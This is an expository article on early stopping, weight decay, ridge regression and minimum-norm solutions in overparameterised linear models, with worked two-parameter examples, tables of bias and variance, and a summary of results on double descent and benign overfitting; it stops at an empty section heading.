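# Early Stopping, Weight Decay and Minimum-Norm Solutions in Overparameterised Models

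## Overparameterised models and what it means to restrict movement

A model is overparameterised when it has enough adjustable numbers (its parameters, or weights) to fit every training example exactly in many different ways. Many modern neural networks are overparameterised. *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization* (Zhang, Bengio and colleagues, 2016) describes a small image classifier with 1,649,402 parameters trained on 50,000 pictures, or about 33 parameters per picture. The data alone cannot determine the values of so many parameters, so the values also depend on the training procedure, through where the parameters start and how far they move from there.

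A model's training error is its average error on the examples used to fit it, and its test error is its average error on new examples from the same source. A model that overfits has learned chance features of its training sample, such as wrong labels, and its test error is much higher than its training error. A model that underfits is too rigid to capture the real pattern, so both errors are high.

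Suppose we draw many training sets of the same size from the same source and fit a model to each. Bias is the gap between the models' average prediction and the right answer, and variance is the scatter of their predictions around that average. For squared error, the expected test error is the squared bias plus the variance plus the noise in the labels, which no predictor can remove. Excess risk is the test error above the lowest level that any predictor in the model class can reach. Restricting the parameters usually lowers the variance part of the error and raises the bias part, as Wu, Bartlett and colleagues (2026) explain for stronger regularisation in linear regression in *Risk Comparisons in Linear Regression*.

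Gradient descent is the standard way to fit the parameters. It computes the slope of the training loss with respect to every parameter and takes a small step downhill:

w ← w − η∇L(w)

Here w is the vector of parameters, L the training loss and η the step size. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) estimates the gradient from one example, or a small batch, at each step. Training time t is the step size multiplied by the number of steps. Gradient flow is the idealised version of gradient descent with infinitely small steps.

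A model interpolates its data when it fits every training example exactly, including the noise. Regularisation is any preference for some solutions over others. Explicit regularisation is added to the objective or the update, for example as a penalty on large parameters. Implicit regularisation comes from the optimiser, its starting point and its stopping time, with no added penalty. *Basic Inequalities for First-Order Optimization with Applications to Statistical Risk Analysis* (2025) divides research on implicit regularisation into work on the point that an algorithm approaches if it runs forever and work on the points it passes through after a finite number of steps.

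### An example with two parameters

Take a model with two parameters that predicts w1·x1 + w2·x2, and give it a single training example with inputs (1, 2) and label 5. An exact fit needs

w1 + 2·w2 = 5

A line of points satisfies this equation, including (1, 2), (3, 1), (5, 0) and (101, −48). All have zero training error, but their predictions differ on almost all other inputs. For a new input (2, −1), the first predicts 0, the second 5 and the last 250. The training data gives no reason to prefer any of these predictions.

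Gradient descent on the loss ½(w1 + 2·w2 − 5)² with step size 0.1 halves the remaining error at each step. From (0, 0), the parameters go to (0.5, 1), then (0.75, 1.5), then (0.875, 1.75), and converge to (1, 2). This is the shortest solution, with length √5, or about 2.24. From (2, −1), they go to (2.5, 0), then (2.75, 0.5), and converge to (3, 1). This solution is longer, with length about 3.16, but it is the nearest to the starting point (2, −1), at a distance of about 2.24 compared with about 3.16 for (1, 2).

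The reason is that the gradient equals the current error multiplied by the input (1, 2), so every step is parallel to (1, 2). Moving the parameters in the perpendicular direction, (2, −1), would not change the training prediction, so the loss has no slope in that direction. The parameters' component along (2, −1) therefore keeps its initial value throughout training.

The same argument works for any number of parameters and examples. With the inputs as rows of a matrix X and the labels in a vector y, the gradient of squared error is proportional to Xᵀ(Xw − y), which is a weighted sum of the training inputs. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi (2018), in *Overparameterized Nonlinear Learning*, split the parameter vector into a part in the span of the inputs and a part perpendicular to every input. The data determine the first part of any exact fit, and gradient descent leaves the second part at its starting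 value. Exact fits differ only in the second part, so the one that keeps its starting value there is the closest to the start. As *Neural Network Approximation* (2020) points out, the distance from this fit to the shortest solution is the length of the second part of the starting vector. In the example, the starting vector (2, −1) consists entirely of this second part, so its length, √5, is the distance from (3, 1) to (1, 2).

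SGD reaches the same solution because each of its steps is a multiple of one training input. *Stochastic Gradient/Mirror Descent* (2018) proves this for step sizes no larger than 1/‖x‖² for every training input x. *Fit without fear* (2021) extends the argument to kernel models, which are linear in a fixed and possibly infinite set of features. A neural network's gradient directions change as its parameters move, so there is no fixed set of directions that training leaves untouched. Oymak and Soltanolkotabi therefore prove only an approximate version, for models whose gradients behave well and change little near the starting parameters.

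### Four ways to hold parameters back

Early stopping means ending training before the training loss reaches its minimum. This limits how far the parameters move from their initialisation, wherever that is. In the example, stopping after one step leaves the parameters at (0.5, 1) or (2.5, 0), depending on where they started. Early stopping has no explicit penalty, but in least squares one can derive a penalty with the same effect. *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning* (2026) describes it as a quadratic penalty that depends on the data and fades as training continues. Specifying it in full for p parameters can take p(p + 1)/2 numbers.

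A ridge penalty takes one number, λ. Ridge regression minimises

(1/2n)‖Xw − y‖² + (λ/2)‖w‖²

where n is the number of examples. The second term charges for the squared length of the parameter vector, so ridge limits length and holds the parameters near zero. For any λ above zero the objective has a single minimum, and the starting point has no influence on where it lies. In the example the minimum is at 5/(5 + λ) times (1, 2). With λ = 5 this is (0.5, 1), exactly where early stopping left the parameters after one step from the origin.

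Weight decay acts on the update. Each step first shrinks every parameter by a small fraction and then applies the gradient:

w ← (1 − ηλ_wd)w − η∇L(w)

Weight decay also limits length and pulls towards zero, but it does so slowly. With plain gradient descent, it is the same as adding a ridge penalty of strength λ_wd to the loss, though this is not true of adaptive optimisers such as AdamW, a common choice for language models. Krogh and Hertz (1991), in *A Simple Weight Decay Can Improve Generalization*, proved that in a linear network weight decay suppresses the irrelevant components of the weight vector, which plain gradient descent does not change. If the example starts from (2, −1) with λ_wd = 0.01 and the same step size as before, the gradient fits the label within about a dozen steps, while the decay removes a thousandth of the unseen component per step. The parameters are at about (2.81,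 1.09) after 100 steps, still close to the solution nearest the start, and at about (1.01, 1.99) after 5,000. A weight-decay coefficient is therefore hard to interpret without knowing the length of the training run.

The minimum-norm solution is the exact fit with the shortest parameter vector, (1, 2) in the example. It is also called the ridgeless solution because ridge regression approaches it as λ goes to zero. It limits length only in the directions that the data leave free. Training error stays at zero, so choosing this solution does not by itself stop a model from fitting noise. Gradient descent on squared error reaches it without any penalty, provided that training starts from zero or from a combination of the training inputs. With the logistic loss, a standard choice for classification, the parameters of an overparameterised linear model grow without limit and only their direction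 settles. *Benefits of Early Stopping in Gradient Descent for Overparameterized Logistic Regression* (Wu, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) restates this result before comparing that limit with early stopping.

Much of the theory assumes that training starts at zero, in which case all four devices hold the parameters near the same point. Real networks start from random values, and fine-tuning (further training of an already trained model) starts from the pretrained weights, so the choice of device matters a good deal. Early stopping keeps the parameters close to the pretrained weights, while weight decay in its usual form pulls them away from those weights and towards zero. The choice also matters for weak-to-strong generalisation, where a strong model learns from a weaker model's labels and an exact fit would copy the weaker model's mistakes.

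### A short history

Weight decay was already in use when Krogh and Hertz set out to explain why it worked. Besides its effect on irrelevant components, they showed that the right amount of decay suppresses part of the damage from noisy labels. They then tested it on NetTalk, a task of converting written English words to sounds, using a network of about 8,400 weights and between 400 and 5,000 training words. Weight decay clearly reduced generalisation error, but it reduced the rate of outright mistakes less. For networks with hidden layers, their theory was a linear approximation around a solution, and they conceded that no one could prove the minimum-norm solution was best. They still thought it a sensible choice, probably the one Ockham's razor would favour.

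Early stopping spread as a practical rule in the same years. Around 1990, Morgan and Bourlard, in *Generalization and Parameter Estimation in Feedforward Nets*, trained networks of different sizes on 64 artificial data points in 16 classes and tested them during training. Their largest network had ten times as many weights as there were numbers in the training inputs. Between 5,000 and 10,000 passes, its training accuracy rose from 47.2% to 91.1%, while its test accuracy fell from 40.5% to 28.1%. The remedy was to monitor performance on held-out data and stop when it no longer improved.

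Early stopping was already in wide use when Prechelt (1998) published *Automatic Early Stopping Using Cross Validation*, but most people chose its details ad hoc. The textbook version sets aside part of the training data as a validation set, checks the error on it every few passes and stops at the first rise. Real error curves are uneven, and one of Prechelt's had 16 local minima before serious overfitting began. He compared 14 stopping criteria over 1,296 training runs on 12 problems and found that those that stopped later lowered test error by about 4% but took roughly four times as long to train. Theory gave him little help because it then covered only linear networks.

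Zhang and colleagues (usually cited as 2017) gave the question its present form when they found that standard image networks can fit randomly assigned labels, and so have the capacity to memorise their training sets. Yet the same networks generalise well when the labels are real. Classical learning theory guarantees a small gap between training and test error when the class of models is limited enough, so the guarantee does not cover a class that can memorise anything. Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn (2026), in *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor*, give a short argument for why better bounds of this kind cannot solve the problem. If even the best possible classifier errs on a fraction q of cases because of noise, a model with zero training error has a gap of at least q, so no amount of data can bring a bound on that gap below q.

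One reply is that gradient descent ends at a solution with a small norm, and that such solutions are simple. Zhang and colleagues raised this idea for linear models but also doubted it. On the MNIST set of handwritten digits, the minimum-norm fit to raw pixels had a norm of about 220 and a test error of 1.2%. After a wavelet transform of the images, the norm rose to 390 but the error fell to 0.6%. This is weaker evidence against the idea than it seems, because the two fits use different features, and halving every feature would double the norm without changing any prediction. The comparison does show that norms are informative only relative to fixed features.

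Sterkenburg and colleagues go further, arguing that the word "simplicity" is used in place of a theorem connecting an individual model's low norm to good generalisation. They know of no such theorem. This objection seems right for norm alone. Some theorems establish that the minimum-norm solution of a linear regression has vanishing excess risk even with noisy labels, but they also require conditions on how the inputs vary.

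### What the evidence can show

An exact calculation, like the one for two parameters, leaves no doubt about cause and effect, but it concerns a model far simpler than the networks people train. A theorem on test error covers every problem that meets its assumptions, but those can be far from practice. For example, the stopping time in one of the logistic regression results depends on the true parameters, which no practitioner knows. Morgan and Bourlard used artificial data because the experimenter can vary one property at a time, though they warned that such data generally produce different behaviour from real data. Experiments on real networks are directly relevant but rarely isolate one cause. Weight decay, for example, sometimes helps the optimiser reduce the training loss, as Zhang and colleagues note, so a lower test error after switching it on need not come from shorter parameter vectors.

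## Exact calculations for linear models: gradient descent, ridge and weight decay

Gradient descent, ridge regression and weight decay all have exact solutions when the loss is squared error. We can derive them by choosing coordinates in which the parameters no longer affect one another, which splits a problem with a million parameters into a million one-parameter problems. The same formulas apply to any model that is linear in fixed features, however complicated those features are.

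### One direction at a time

The right coordinates are along the eigenvectors of the p × p matrix XᵀX/n, where p is the number of parameters. These eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in parameter space. For an eigenvector v of length one, the eigenvalue s is the average of (x·v)² over the n training inputs x. If s is large, a small move along v changes the training predictions a lot. If s is zero, every training input is perpendicular to v, so no move along v changes any training prediction. At most n eigenvalues can be positive, so a model with p > n has at least p − n perpendicular directions with s = 0. In the two-parameter example, s = 5 along (1, 2) and s = 0 along (2, −1).

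Let a be the component of the parameter vector w along v, and b the component of Xᵀy/n along v. Under gradient flow,

da/dt = b − s·a

No other component of w appears in this equation. If s is positive, the value of a that fits the data best is b/s, and a run that starts from zero reaches

a(t) = (1 − exp(−st)) · b/s

By time t, gradient flow has fitted a fraction 1 − exp(−st) of the component along the direction. If s is zero, b is also zero, so a stays at its initial value.

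For ridge regression, setting the slope of the objective to zero gives (s + λ)a = b, or

a = s/(s + λ) · b/s

Ridge keeps a share s/(s + λ). Both methods shrink the same least-squares fit, and they shrink it more in weak directions (those with small s) than in strong ones. Ali, Kolter and Tibshirani (2019) based their comparison of the two methods on these two formulas in *A Continuous-Time View of Early Stopping for Least Squares*.

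Real training takes finite steps, and after k gradient descent steps of size η the learned share is 1 − (1 − ηs)^k. *On Regularization via Early Stopping for Least Squares Regression* (Sonthalia, Lok and Rebrova, 2024) extends this to any schedule of step sizes η₁, η₂, …, for which the unlearned share is the product of the factors (1 − ηᵢs). When the steps are small, this product is close to exp(−st), where t is the sum of the step sizes. For fixed t, the gap between gradient descent and gradient flow shrinks at least in proportion to the step size.

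### Matching the penalty to the training time

By time t, gradient flow has learned most of a direction if s is well above 1/t and very little of it if s is well below 1/t. Ridge has the same kind of soft cutoff at s = λ, so setting λ = 1/t makes the cutoffs coincide. The methods then also agree closely in weak directions, where s is much smaller than λ, because 1 − exp(−st) and s/(s + λ) are both approximately st.

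The table compares early stopping at t = 10 with ridge at λ = 0.1. Its last column gives, for each direction, the ridge penalty that would reproduce the early-stopped value exactly.

| Eigenvalue s | Share learned by t = 10 | Share kept by ridge, λ = 0.1 | Penalty that would match early stopping |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.000 | 0.909 | 0.00005 |
| 0.1 | 0.632 | 0.500 | 0.058 |
| 0.01 | 0.095 | 0.091 | 0.095 |

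The two methods nearly coincide in the weakest direction, but in the strongest, gradient descent has finished learning while ridge still leaves 9% unlearned. The unlearned share falls exponentially with st under gradient flow but only in proportion to λ/s under ridge. To learn the direction with s = 1 as completely as early stopping does, ridge would need a penalty of about 0.00005, which would also keep more than 99% of the direction with s = 0.01, including its noise. Wu and colleagues prove that in some regression problems this makes ridge's risk larger than that of early stopping by a factor that grows with the number of examples.

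No single λ can make the two columns of shares equal. The exact match needs a different penalty in each direction, and Ali and colleagues derive it as

s / (exp(st) − 1)

This is the data-dependent quadratic penalty mentioned earlier. In least squares the training inputs and the stopping time determine it completely.

For finite steps the formula becomes s/((1 − ηs)^(−k) − 1). With s = 5 and η = 0.1, the penalty matching one step is 5/(2 − 1) = 5, which is why ridge with λ = 5 landed exactly where one step from the origin did in the two-parameter example. The matching penalty is 5/3 after two steps and 5/7 after three, whereas the rule λ = 1/t gives 10, 5 and 3.3 for one, two and three steps. The rule is therefore crude in a direction that gradient descent learns within a few steps, but it is useful for comparing many directions at once.

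Gradient flow can also match ridge if it stops at a different time in each direction. For ridge with λ = 0.1, the matching times are t = 2.4 for s = 1, 6.9 for s = 0.1 and 9.5 for s = 0.01. Sonthalia and colleagues show that a single gradient step from zero reproduces ridge exactly if the step size in each direction is 1/(s + λ). They present direction-specific stopping times as a way to compare the methods and advise against using them as a training recipe, because that would require knowing the eigenvectors first.

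Large steps can be equivalent to a negative ridge penalty. With a step size of 0.3 in the example, the first step from zero overshoots to 1.5 times the exact fit, the same result as ridge with λ = −5/3. Sonthalia and colleagues connect this to earlier findings that the best ridge penalty is sometimes negative.

A looser version of λ = 1/t holds well beyond squared error. Take any smooth convex loss L, start gradient descent from zero and keep the step size small enough. Wu and colleagues, in their paper on logistic regression, show that for every comparison vector u,

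L(w_t) + (1/2t)‖w_t − u‖² ≤ L(u) + (1/2t)‖u‖²

Here w_t is the parameter vector at training time t, and the right-hand side is a ridge-type objective with λ = 1/t, whose minimiser we call u. Because the objective is at least as large at w_t as at u, the distance between w_t and u is at most 1/√2, or about 71%, of the length of w_t. The angle between them is therefore at most 45 degrees, and the length of w_t is between 0.585 and 3.415 times that of u. These bounds are wide, but they cannot be much narrower without further assumptions, because for some convex losses the paths of w_t and u end at different points.

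### Where the paths from zero end

For squared error, the gradient descent and ridge paths end at the same point. In each direction that the data constrain (s > 0), 1 − exp(−st) goes to 1 as t goes to infinity, and s/(s + λ) goes to 1 as λ goes to zero, so the component converges to b/s under both methods. In the free directions, both methods leave the component at zero.

This limit is the minimum-norm solution, which is (1, 2) in the example. Exact fits differ only in their free components, so the one with the smallest norm is the one whose free components are all zero.

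The time training takes to get close to its limit depends on the smallest positive eigenvalue. Learning 99% of a direction with eigenvalue s takes about 4.6/s, which is 4.6 for s = 1 and about 460 for s = 0.01. Directions with small eigenvalues also contribute little to the training loss, so a run can be far from the minimum-norm solution long after that loss has become small.

If the step sizes shrink so fast that their sum is finite, t never exceeds that sum. Gradient descent then never reaches the minimum-norm solution, however long it runs, so the schedule acts as a form of early stopping.

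### Starting away from zero

Suppose that training starts at a vector w0 with component a0 along v. Gradient flow then gives

a(t) = exp(−st)·a0 + (1 − exp(−st))·b/s

In a constrained direction the influence of the start fades at rate s. In a free direction s is zero, so a(t) equals a0 for ever. Weight decay with coefficient λ_wd changes both the rate and the destination:

a(t) = exp(−(s + λ_wd)t)·a0 + (1 − exp(−(s + λ_wd)t))·b/(s + λ_wd)

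In a free direction this reduces to exp(−λ_wd·t)·a0, so weight decay erases the starting value a0 if training runs for much longer than 1/λ_wd, however small λ_wd is. Sonthalia and colleagues prove the discrete version for any starting value, any penalty and any schedule of steps.

From (2, −1) in the two-parameter example, the whole starting vector lies in the free direction. Plain gradient flow follows the straight line

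(2, −1) + (1 − exp(−5t))·(1, 2)

and early stopping picks a point on this line, which ends at (3, 1). With λ_wd = 0.01 the parameters come close to (3, 1) and then make the slow drift towards (1, 2) described earlier, losing half of the starting vector in a time of about 69, or nearly 700 steps of size 0.1. Throughout the drift the training prediction stays at about 4.99 against a label of 5. The prediction for a new input (2, −1) meanwhile falls from about 5 to about 0. Nothing in the training loss reveals this change.

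Boursier, Pesme and Dragomir (2025), in *A Theoretical Framework for Grokking*, show more generally that the order of the limits λ_wd → 0 and t → ∞ matters. The example ends at (3, 1) if λ_wd goes to zero first, and at (1, 2) if t goes to infinity first. They prove that the same two phases occur for a broad class of losses, including nonlinear ones, whose solutions form a smooth surface. The parameters first follow the path without decay to a point on that surface. Then, at times of order 1/λ_wd, they move along it in the direction that shortens the parameter vector fastest. The proof requires the path without decay to remain bounded, which rules out logistic regression on separable data. The result concerns only optimisation and does not imply that test error improves during the second phase.

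Calculating test error requires an assumption about the true answer. In *To Grok Grokking*, Xu, Vardi and Safran (2026) study linear regression in which a true linear rule generates the labels without noise. Training starts from random values unrelated to that rule. In the free directions, these values only increase test error, which stays high until weight decay has removed them. This is an instance of grokking, in which test error falls long after training error.

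The main experiment by Xu and colleagues uses 1,000 parameters, 100 examples, a step size of 1 and a decay coefficient of 0.0001. For these settings, their formulas imply that the training error falls below 0.01 within roughly 1,500 steps, while the test error stays above 0.01 for at least 12,000. Reducing the decay coefficient tenfold makes the test error take about ten times longer to fall below 0.01, but barely affects the time for the training error. Larger random initial parameters lengthen both times, but only logarithmically. Xu and colleagues measured both times over a range of settings and found that they varied as the formulas predict.

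This result relies on noise-free labels and uninformative starting values. With noisy labels the proof fails, and a very small decay coefficient may prevent good generalisation. This fits the formulas, since weak decay removes the starting values but leaves the fitted noise almost unchanged. Starting values can also be informative. If the true parameters in the example were (3, 1), plain gradient descent from (2, −1) would reach them, but long training with weight decay would then move away from them. A pretrained model is presumably closer to this case, because its initial values carry information from earlier training.

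One can keep an explicit penalty and avoid the pull towards zero by anchoring the penalty at the start:

(1/2n)‖Xw − y‖² + (λ/2)‖w − w0‖²

In terms of the displacement w − w0, this is ordinary ridge regression on the labels that remain after subtracting the initial predictions Xw0. Every formula for a zero start then applies to the displacement. Free directions keep their initial values, and λ = 1/t again matches the penalty to a stopping time. In the example the minimum is at

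(2, −1) + 5/(5 + λ)·(1, 2)

With λ = 5 this is (2.5, 0), the point that early stopping reached after one step. As λ goes to zero, it approaches (3, 1). In the work on fine-tuning, this penalty is called L2-SP.

### How much the difference costs in error

The shares also give the expected error. Suppose that the labels are y = Xw* + noise, where w* holds the true parameters and the noise has mean zero, variance σ² and no correlation between examples. Along a direction with eigenvalue s, the least-squares value b/s is then the true component a* plus noise of variance σ²/(ns). A method that starts from zero and keeps a share g of that value has expected squared error

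(1 − g)²·a*² + g²·σ²/(ns)

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. The next table lists the squared bias as a fraction of a*² and the variance in units of σ²/n.

| Eigenvalue s | Bias, t = 10 | Bias, λ = 0.1 | Variance, t = 10 | Variance, λ = 0.1 | Variance, exact fit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.000 | 0.008 | 1.00 | 0.83 | 1 |
| 0.1 | 0.135 | 0.250 | 4.00 | 2.50 | 10 |
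| 0.01 | 0.819 | 0.826 | 0.91 | 0.83 | 100 |

An exact fit has no bias in these directions, but its variance in the weakest one is about a hundred times that of early stopping or ridge. The difference between early stopping and ridge is much smaller. Early stopping always has lower bias and higher variance than ridge.

Ali and colleagues show that at λ = 1/t, gradient flow keeps at most 1.2985 times the share that ridge keeps in each direction, with the largest ratio where st is about 1.8. Its variance is therefore at most 1.2985², or 1.6862, times that of ridge, and its bias is never larger. Summing over the directions shows that the risk of gradient flow is at most 1.69 times that of ridge, for every stopping time.

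This bound holds for any training inputs, any number of parameters and any true w*, given the noise model above, a start at zero and very small steps. It applies whether risk means the squared distance from w* or the squared prediction error at the training inputs. The bound is one-sided, because in strong directions with little noise, gradient flow's risk can be a tiny fraction of ridge's at the matched penalty.

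Prediction error on new inputs is harder to bound because new inputs generally vary along different directions from those of the training sample. Errors in separate directions then no longer simply add up, and the cross terms can have either sign. Ali and colleagues recover the factor of 1.69 only on average over a spherical prior, under which the true parameters are random and uncorrelated, with mean zero and the same variance in every direction, so the cross terms average out. They did not know whether the bound held for a particular w*. Wu and colleagues later proved that the prediction error of gradient descent stays within a constant factor of ridge's for a much wider range of true parameters, but they need stronger assumptions about the inputs, and their constant can exceed 1.69.

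In practice one would tune t and λ separately. Under the spherical prior, Ali and colleagues show that the risk of the best-tuned gradient flow is between 1 and 1.2147 times that of the best-tuned ridge, on new inputs as well as old ones. The lower limit of 1 might suggest that ridge is the better method, but it follows from the prior. If a* has variance τ² in every direction, the share that minimises the expected error is

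g = s / (s + σ²/(nτ²))

This is the ridge formula with λ = σ²/(nτ²), so no other choice of shares can do better. If the prior and the noise are also normally distributed, no estimator of any kind can do better. The comparison therefore favours ridge, and it is a good result for early stopping that it does at most 21% worse than ridge.

The gap was smaller still in simulations by Ali and colleagues. With 1,000 independent Gaussian features, 500 examples and a signal as strong as the noise, gradient flow's risk was at most 1.2164 times ridge's when λ = 1/t. When both methods were tuned, the ratio was 1.0036. When they were compared at equal parameter length instead, the ratio never rose above 1.0050. At least in this setting, matching the methods by length therefore brings their risks much closer than setting λ = 1/t, though Ali and colleagues had no theory to explain why. Results were broadly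 similar for correlated features, for two other feature distributions and with more examples than parameters.

A different prior would favour early stopping. Gradient flow stopped at time t is the best possible estimator under a normal prior whose variance in each direction is (σ²/n)(exp(st) − 1)/s, where s is the eigenvalue for that direction. At t = 10 this variance is about 22,000, 17 and 10.5 times σ²/n for eigenvalues of 1, 0.1 and 0.01, whereas ridge with λ = 0.1 corresponds to a variance of 10σ²/n in every direction. Early stopping therefore suits problems in which the strong directions of the inputs carry most of the signal. Whether real data are like this is an empirical question.

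Whether early stopping helps depends on the optimal share, which is below 1 whenever there is noise. Under the spherical prior, an unpenalised run that continues to an exact fit therefore exceeds the optimal share in every constrained direction. Sonthalia and colleagues prove that some finite stopping time is then at least as good as any later one, for constant step sizes and many other schedules. They also show that early stopping brings no benefit if the ridge penalty is large enough to keep the final shares at or below the optimum.

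These results also hold for a nonzero start w0 if the prior is placed on the difference between w0 and the true parameters, as Sonthalia and colleagues do. The constants 1.69 and 1.2147 then apply to early stopping from w0 compared with the penalty anchored at w0. They do not apply to early stopping compared with ordinary weight decay, because the two methods treat the free directions differently and either can be worse by any factor. In the example with noiseless labels, gradient descent from (2, −1) has no error in the long run if the truth is (3, 1) and a squared parameter error of 5 if the truth is (1, 2). Weak decay over a long run has an error of 5 in the first case and none in the second.

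## Theorems on test error in linear regression

The formulas above give the expected error in terms of the eigenvalues of the training inputs. The theorems in this section derive those eigenvalues from an assumption about how the inputs vary, which gives the test error as a function of the number of parameters, the number of examples and the amount of noise.

### Isotropic inputs

The simplest assumption is that inputs are isotropic, meaning that the features are independent with mean zero and variance 1. No direction then has more variance than any other, except by chance in the sample. Let the true parameter vector have length 1 and the label noise have variance σ². Predicting zero for every input then gives an excess risk of 1, which is a useful benchmark.

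Hastie, Montanari and colleagues (2019), in *Surprises in High-Dimensional Ridgeless Least Squares Interpolation*, let the number of parameters p and the number of examples n grow together with a fixed aspect ratio γ = p/n. They show that the excess risk of the ridgeless solution converges to

σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ below 1

(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ above 1

The term 1 − 1/γ is the squared bias. The training inputs span only n of the p directions, and a random n-dimensional subspace contains a fraction n/p of the squared length of the true vector. The rest is in the free directions, where the fit stays at zero. The terms with σ² are variance.

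The best ridge penalty follows from the previous section, where it was σ²/(nτ²) for true parameters of variance τ² in every direction. A squared length of 1 spread over p directions means τ² = 1/p, so

λ* = σ²γ

With isotropic inputs this holds for any true vector of length 1, because no orientation is special. Ali and colleagues credit Dobriban and Wager (2018) with the general limiting formulas for ridge. At the best penalty, the excess risk is simply the average of the unlearned share λ*/(s + λ*) over all p directions. The Marchenko–Pastur law, a standard result on random matrices, describes how the eigenvalues s spread out, and the average comes to

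[γ − 1 − λ* + √((1 − γ + λ*)² + 4γλ*)] / (2γ)

The table evaluates both formulas for σ² = 0.25.

| γ | Ridgeless bias | Ridgeless variance | Ridgeless risk | Best λ | Risk with best ridge |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.125 | 0.18 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 2.25 | 2.25 | 0.225 | 0.35 |
| 1.1 | 0.09 | 2.50 | 2.59 | 0.275 | 0.43 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.5 | 0.64 |
| 4 | 0.75 | 0.08 | 0.83 | 1 | 0.81 |
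| 10 | 0.90 | 0.03 | 0.93 | 2.5 | 0.92 |

The ridgeless risk rises to a peak at γ = 1, where it is infinite in the limit, and then falls again, a pattern called double descent. The peak comes from the direction that the data constrain most weakly. An exact fit has variance σ²/(ns) along a direction with eigenvalue s, and by the Marchenko–Pastur law the smallest positive eigenvalue is close to (1 − √γ)². This eigenvalue is about 1 at γ = 4, 0.17 at γ = 2 and 0.0024 at γ = 1.1, so at γ = 1.1 an exact fit multiplies the noise variance σ²/n by up to about 420.

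The length of the fitted vector peaks at the same γ. The expected squared length is 3.41 at γ = 1.1, 0.75 at γ = 2 and 0.13 at γ = 10, compared with 1 for the true vector. Hastie and colleagues' intuition is that the length falls because the minimum-norm solution can fit the same labels by spreading smaller weights over more features.

A ridge penalty removes the peak because it limits the variance in each direction to σ²/(4nλ), however small s is. With the best penalty at γ = 1.1, this limit is 0.91σ²/n, compared with up to 420σ²/n for the exact fit. The risk with the best penalty therefore rises smoothly with γ. Early stopping has almost the same effect. By the bound of 1.2147 in the previous section, gradient flow with the best stopping time has a risk of at most 0.52 at γ = 1.1.

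If p is fixed, going from γ = 2 to γ = 1.1 in the table means collecting 82% more data. Without a penalty, the extra data more than triples the risk, from 0.75 to 2.59. With the best penalty, it lowers the risk from 0.64 to 0.43.

For isotropic inputs, interpolating is never the best choice when there is noise, and it is often a bad one. At this noise level, an overparameterised ridgeless fit beats predicting zero only when γ is above 4/3, and its lowest error is 0.75, at γ = 2. If the noise variance is at least as large as the signal, the ridgeless fit never beats predicting zero.

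### Does a larger model help?

The table leaves this question open because the true rule always uses exactly the features the model has, so increasing p at fixed n changes the problem along with the model. Hastie and colleagues therefore also study a model that observes only some of the relevant features. The missing features act as extra noise, and adding features reduces that noise.

If the observed features miss a fraction 1/(1 + γ) of the squared signal and σ² stays at 0.25, their formula gives a ridgeless risk above 1 for every γ below 1, so no underparameterised ridgeless fit beats predicting zero. Past the peak, the risk falls to its lowest value, about 0.94, at roughly six parameters per example. A larger model helps here mainly because it avoids the peak. Ridge with the best penalty reaches a risk of 0.84 with only 1.4 parameters per example.

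These formulas describe infinitely large problems, but Hastie and colleagues find that simulations with 200 examples fall close to the predicted curves. They also prove that the limiting ridgeless risk is the same when the Gaussian features are replaced by the outputs of a random one-layer neural network with a suitable activation function. That result assumes the network's weights stay fixed, and they caution that learning the features could change how an interpolating model behaves.

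### How weak directions can absorb noise

Benign overfitting means fitting noisy labels exactly while the excess risk still goes to zero as data grow. It cannot happen with isotropic inputs, because the variance vanishes only as γ goes to infinity, and in that limit the fit loses almost all of the signal. Benign overfitting requires a few high-variance input directions that carry the signal and very many low-variance ones that absorb the noise.

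Bartlett and colleagues (2020) made this precise, and Tsigler and Bartlett (2023) extended their bounds to ridge regression. Let μ₁ ≥ μ₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along the eigenvectors of their population covariance matrix. Unlike the eigenvalues s, they do not depend on the sample. The effective ranks measure how many weak directions remain after the strongest k:

r_k = (sum of μᵢ over i > k) / μ_(k+1)

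R_k = (sum of μᵢ over i > k)² / (sum of μᵢ² over i > k)

If the remaining directions all have the same variance, both ranks equal their number. If a few of them dominate, both are smaller. Let k* be the smallest k for which r_k is at least a constant multiple of n. The k* directions before that point count as strong and the rest as weak. In the form in which Wu and colleagues restate the bounds, noise adds to the ridgeless excess risk an amount of order

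σ²(k*/n + n/R_k*)

The first term is the usual error from estimating k* parameters from n examples. The second is the error from using the weak directions to fit the remaining noise. Both must go to zero for overfitting to be benign.

The second term can be small because, when there are far more weak directions than examples, the weak parts of any two training inputs are almost perpendicular. The model can therefore correct its error on one example by moving its parameters along the weak part of that input, which hardly affects its predictions on the other examples. Most new inputs are also almost perpendicular to these corrections, so the noise remains in the parameters but barely changes the model's predictions on those inputs.

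The weak directions also act as a ridge penalty on the strong ones. Multiplying the weak part of the input matrix by its transpose gives approximately a multiple of the identity matrix, which is the form in which a ridge penalty enters the solution. The strength of this built-in penalty is

λ̃ = (sum of μᵢ over i > k*) / n

With 100 examples, one strong direction of variance 1, and 10,000 weak directions of variance 0.001 each, the weak variances sum to 10, so λ̃ = 0.1. An exact fit recovers about 1/1.1, or 91%, of the strong direction, just as ridge with λ = 0.1 did in the earlier tables. Both effective ranks are 10,000, so k*/n and n/R_k* are each 0.01, and the noise adds only about 2% of its variance to the test error. If the same total variance of 10 were spread over 200 weak directions, n/R_k* would be 0.5 and the exact fit would seriously increase the test error.

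Test error also depends on the true rule. Any part of the rule that lies in the weak directions is not learned, and the built-in penalty keeps the model from fully learning the part in the strong directions. Many weak directions make noise harmless only if the true rule hardly uses them.

Most familiar spectra fail this test. If μᵢ = i^(−2), the variances beyond direction k sum to about 1/k, so r_k is about k. It reaches n only when k* is of order n, and k*/n never vanishes. Every power i^(−a) with a above 1 fails for the same reason, and exponentially decaying spectra fail too. A spectrum that works is

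μᵢ = 1/(i · log^a i), with a > 1

Here r_k grows like k log k, so k* is of order n/log n. The noise's contribution to test error then goes to zero like 1/log n, which is extremely slow, as 1/log n is still 0.07 at a million examples. The other standard case has a few strong directions and a flat tail whose dimension grows much faster than n, as in the example with 10,000 weak directions.

### When the best penalty is zero or negative

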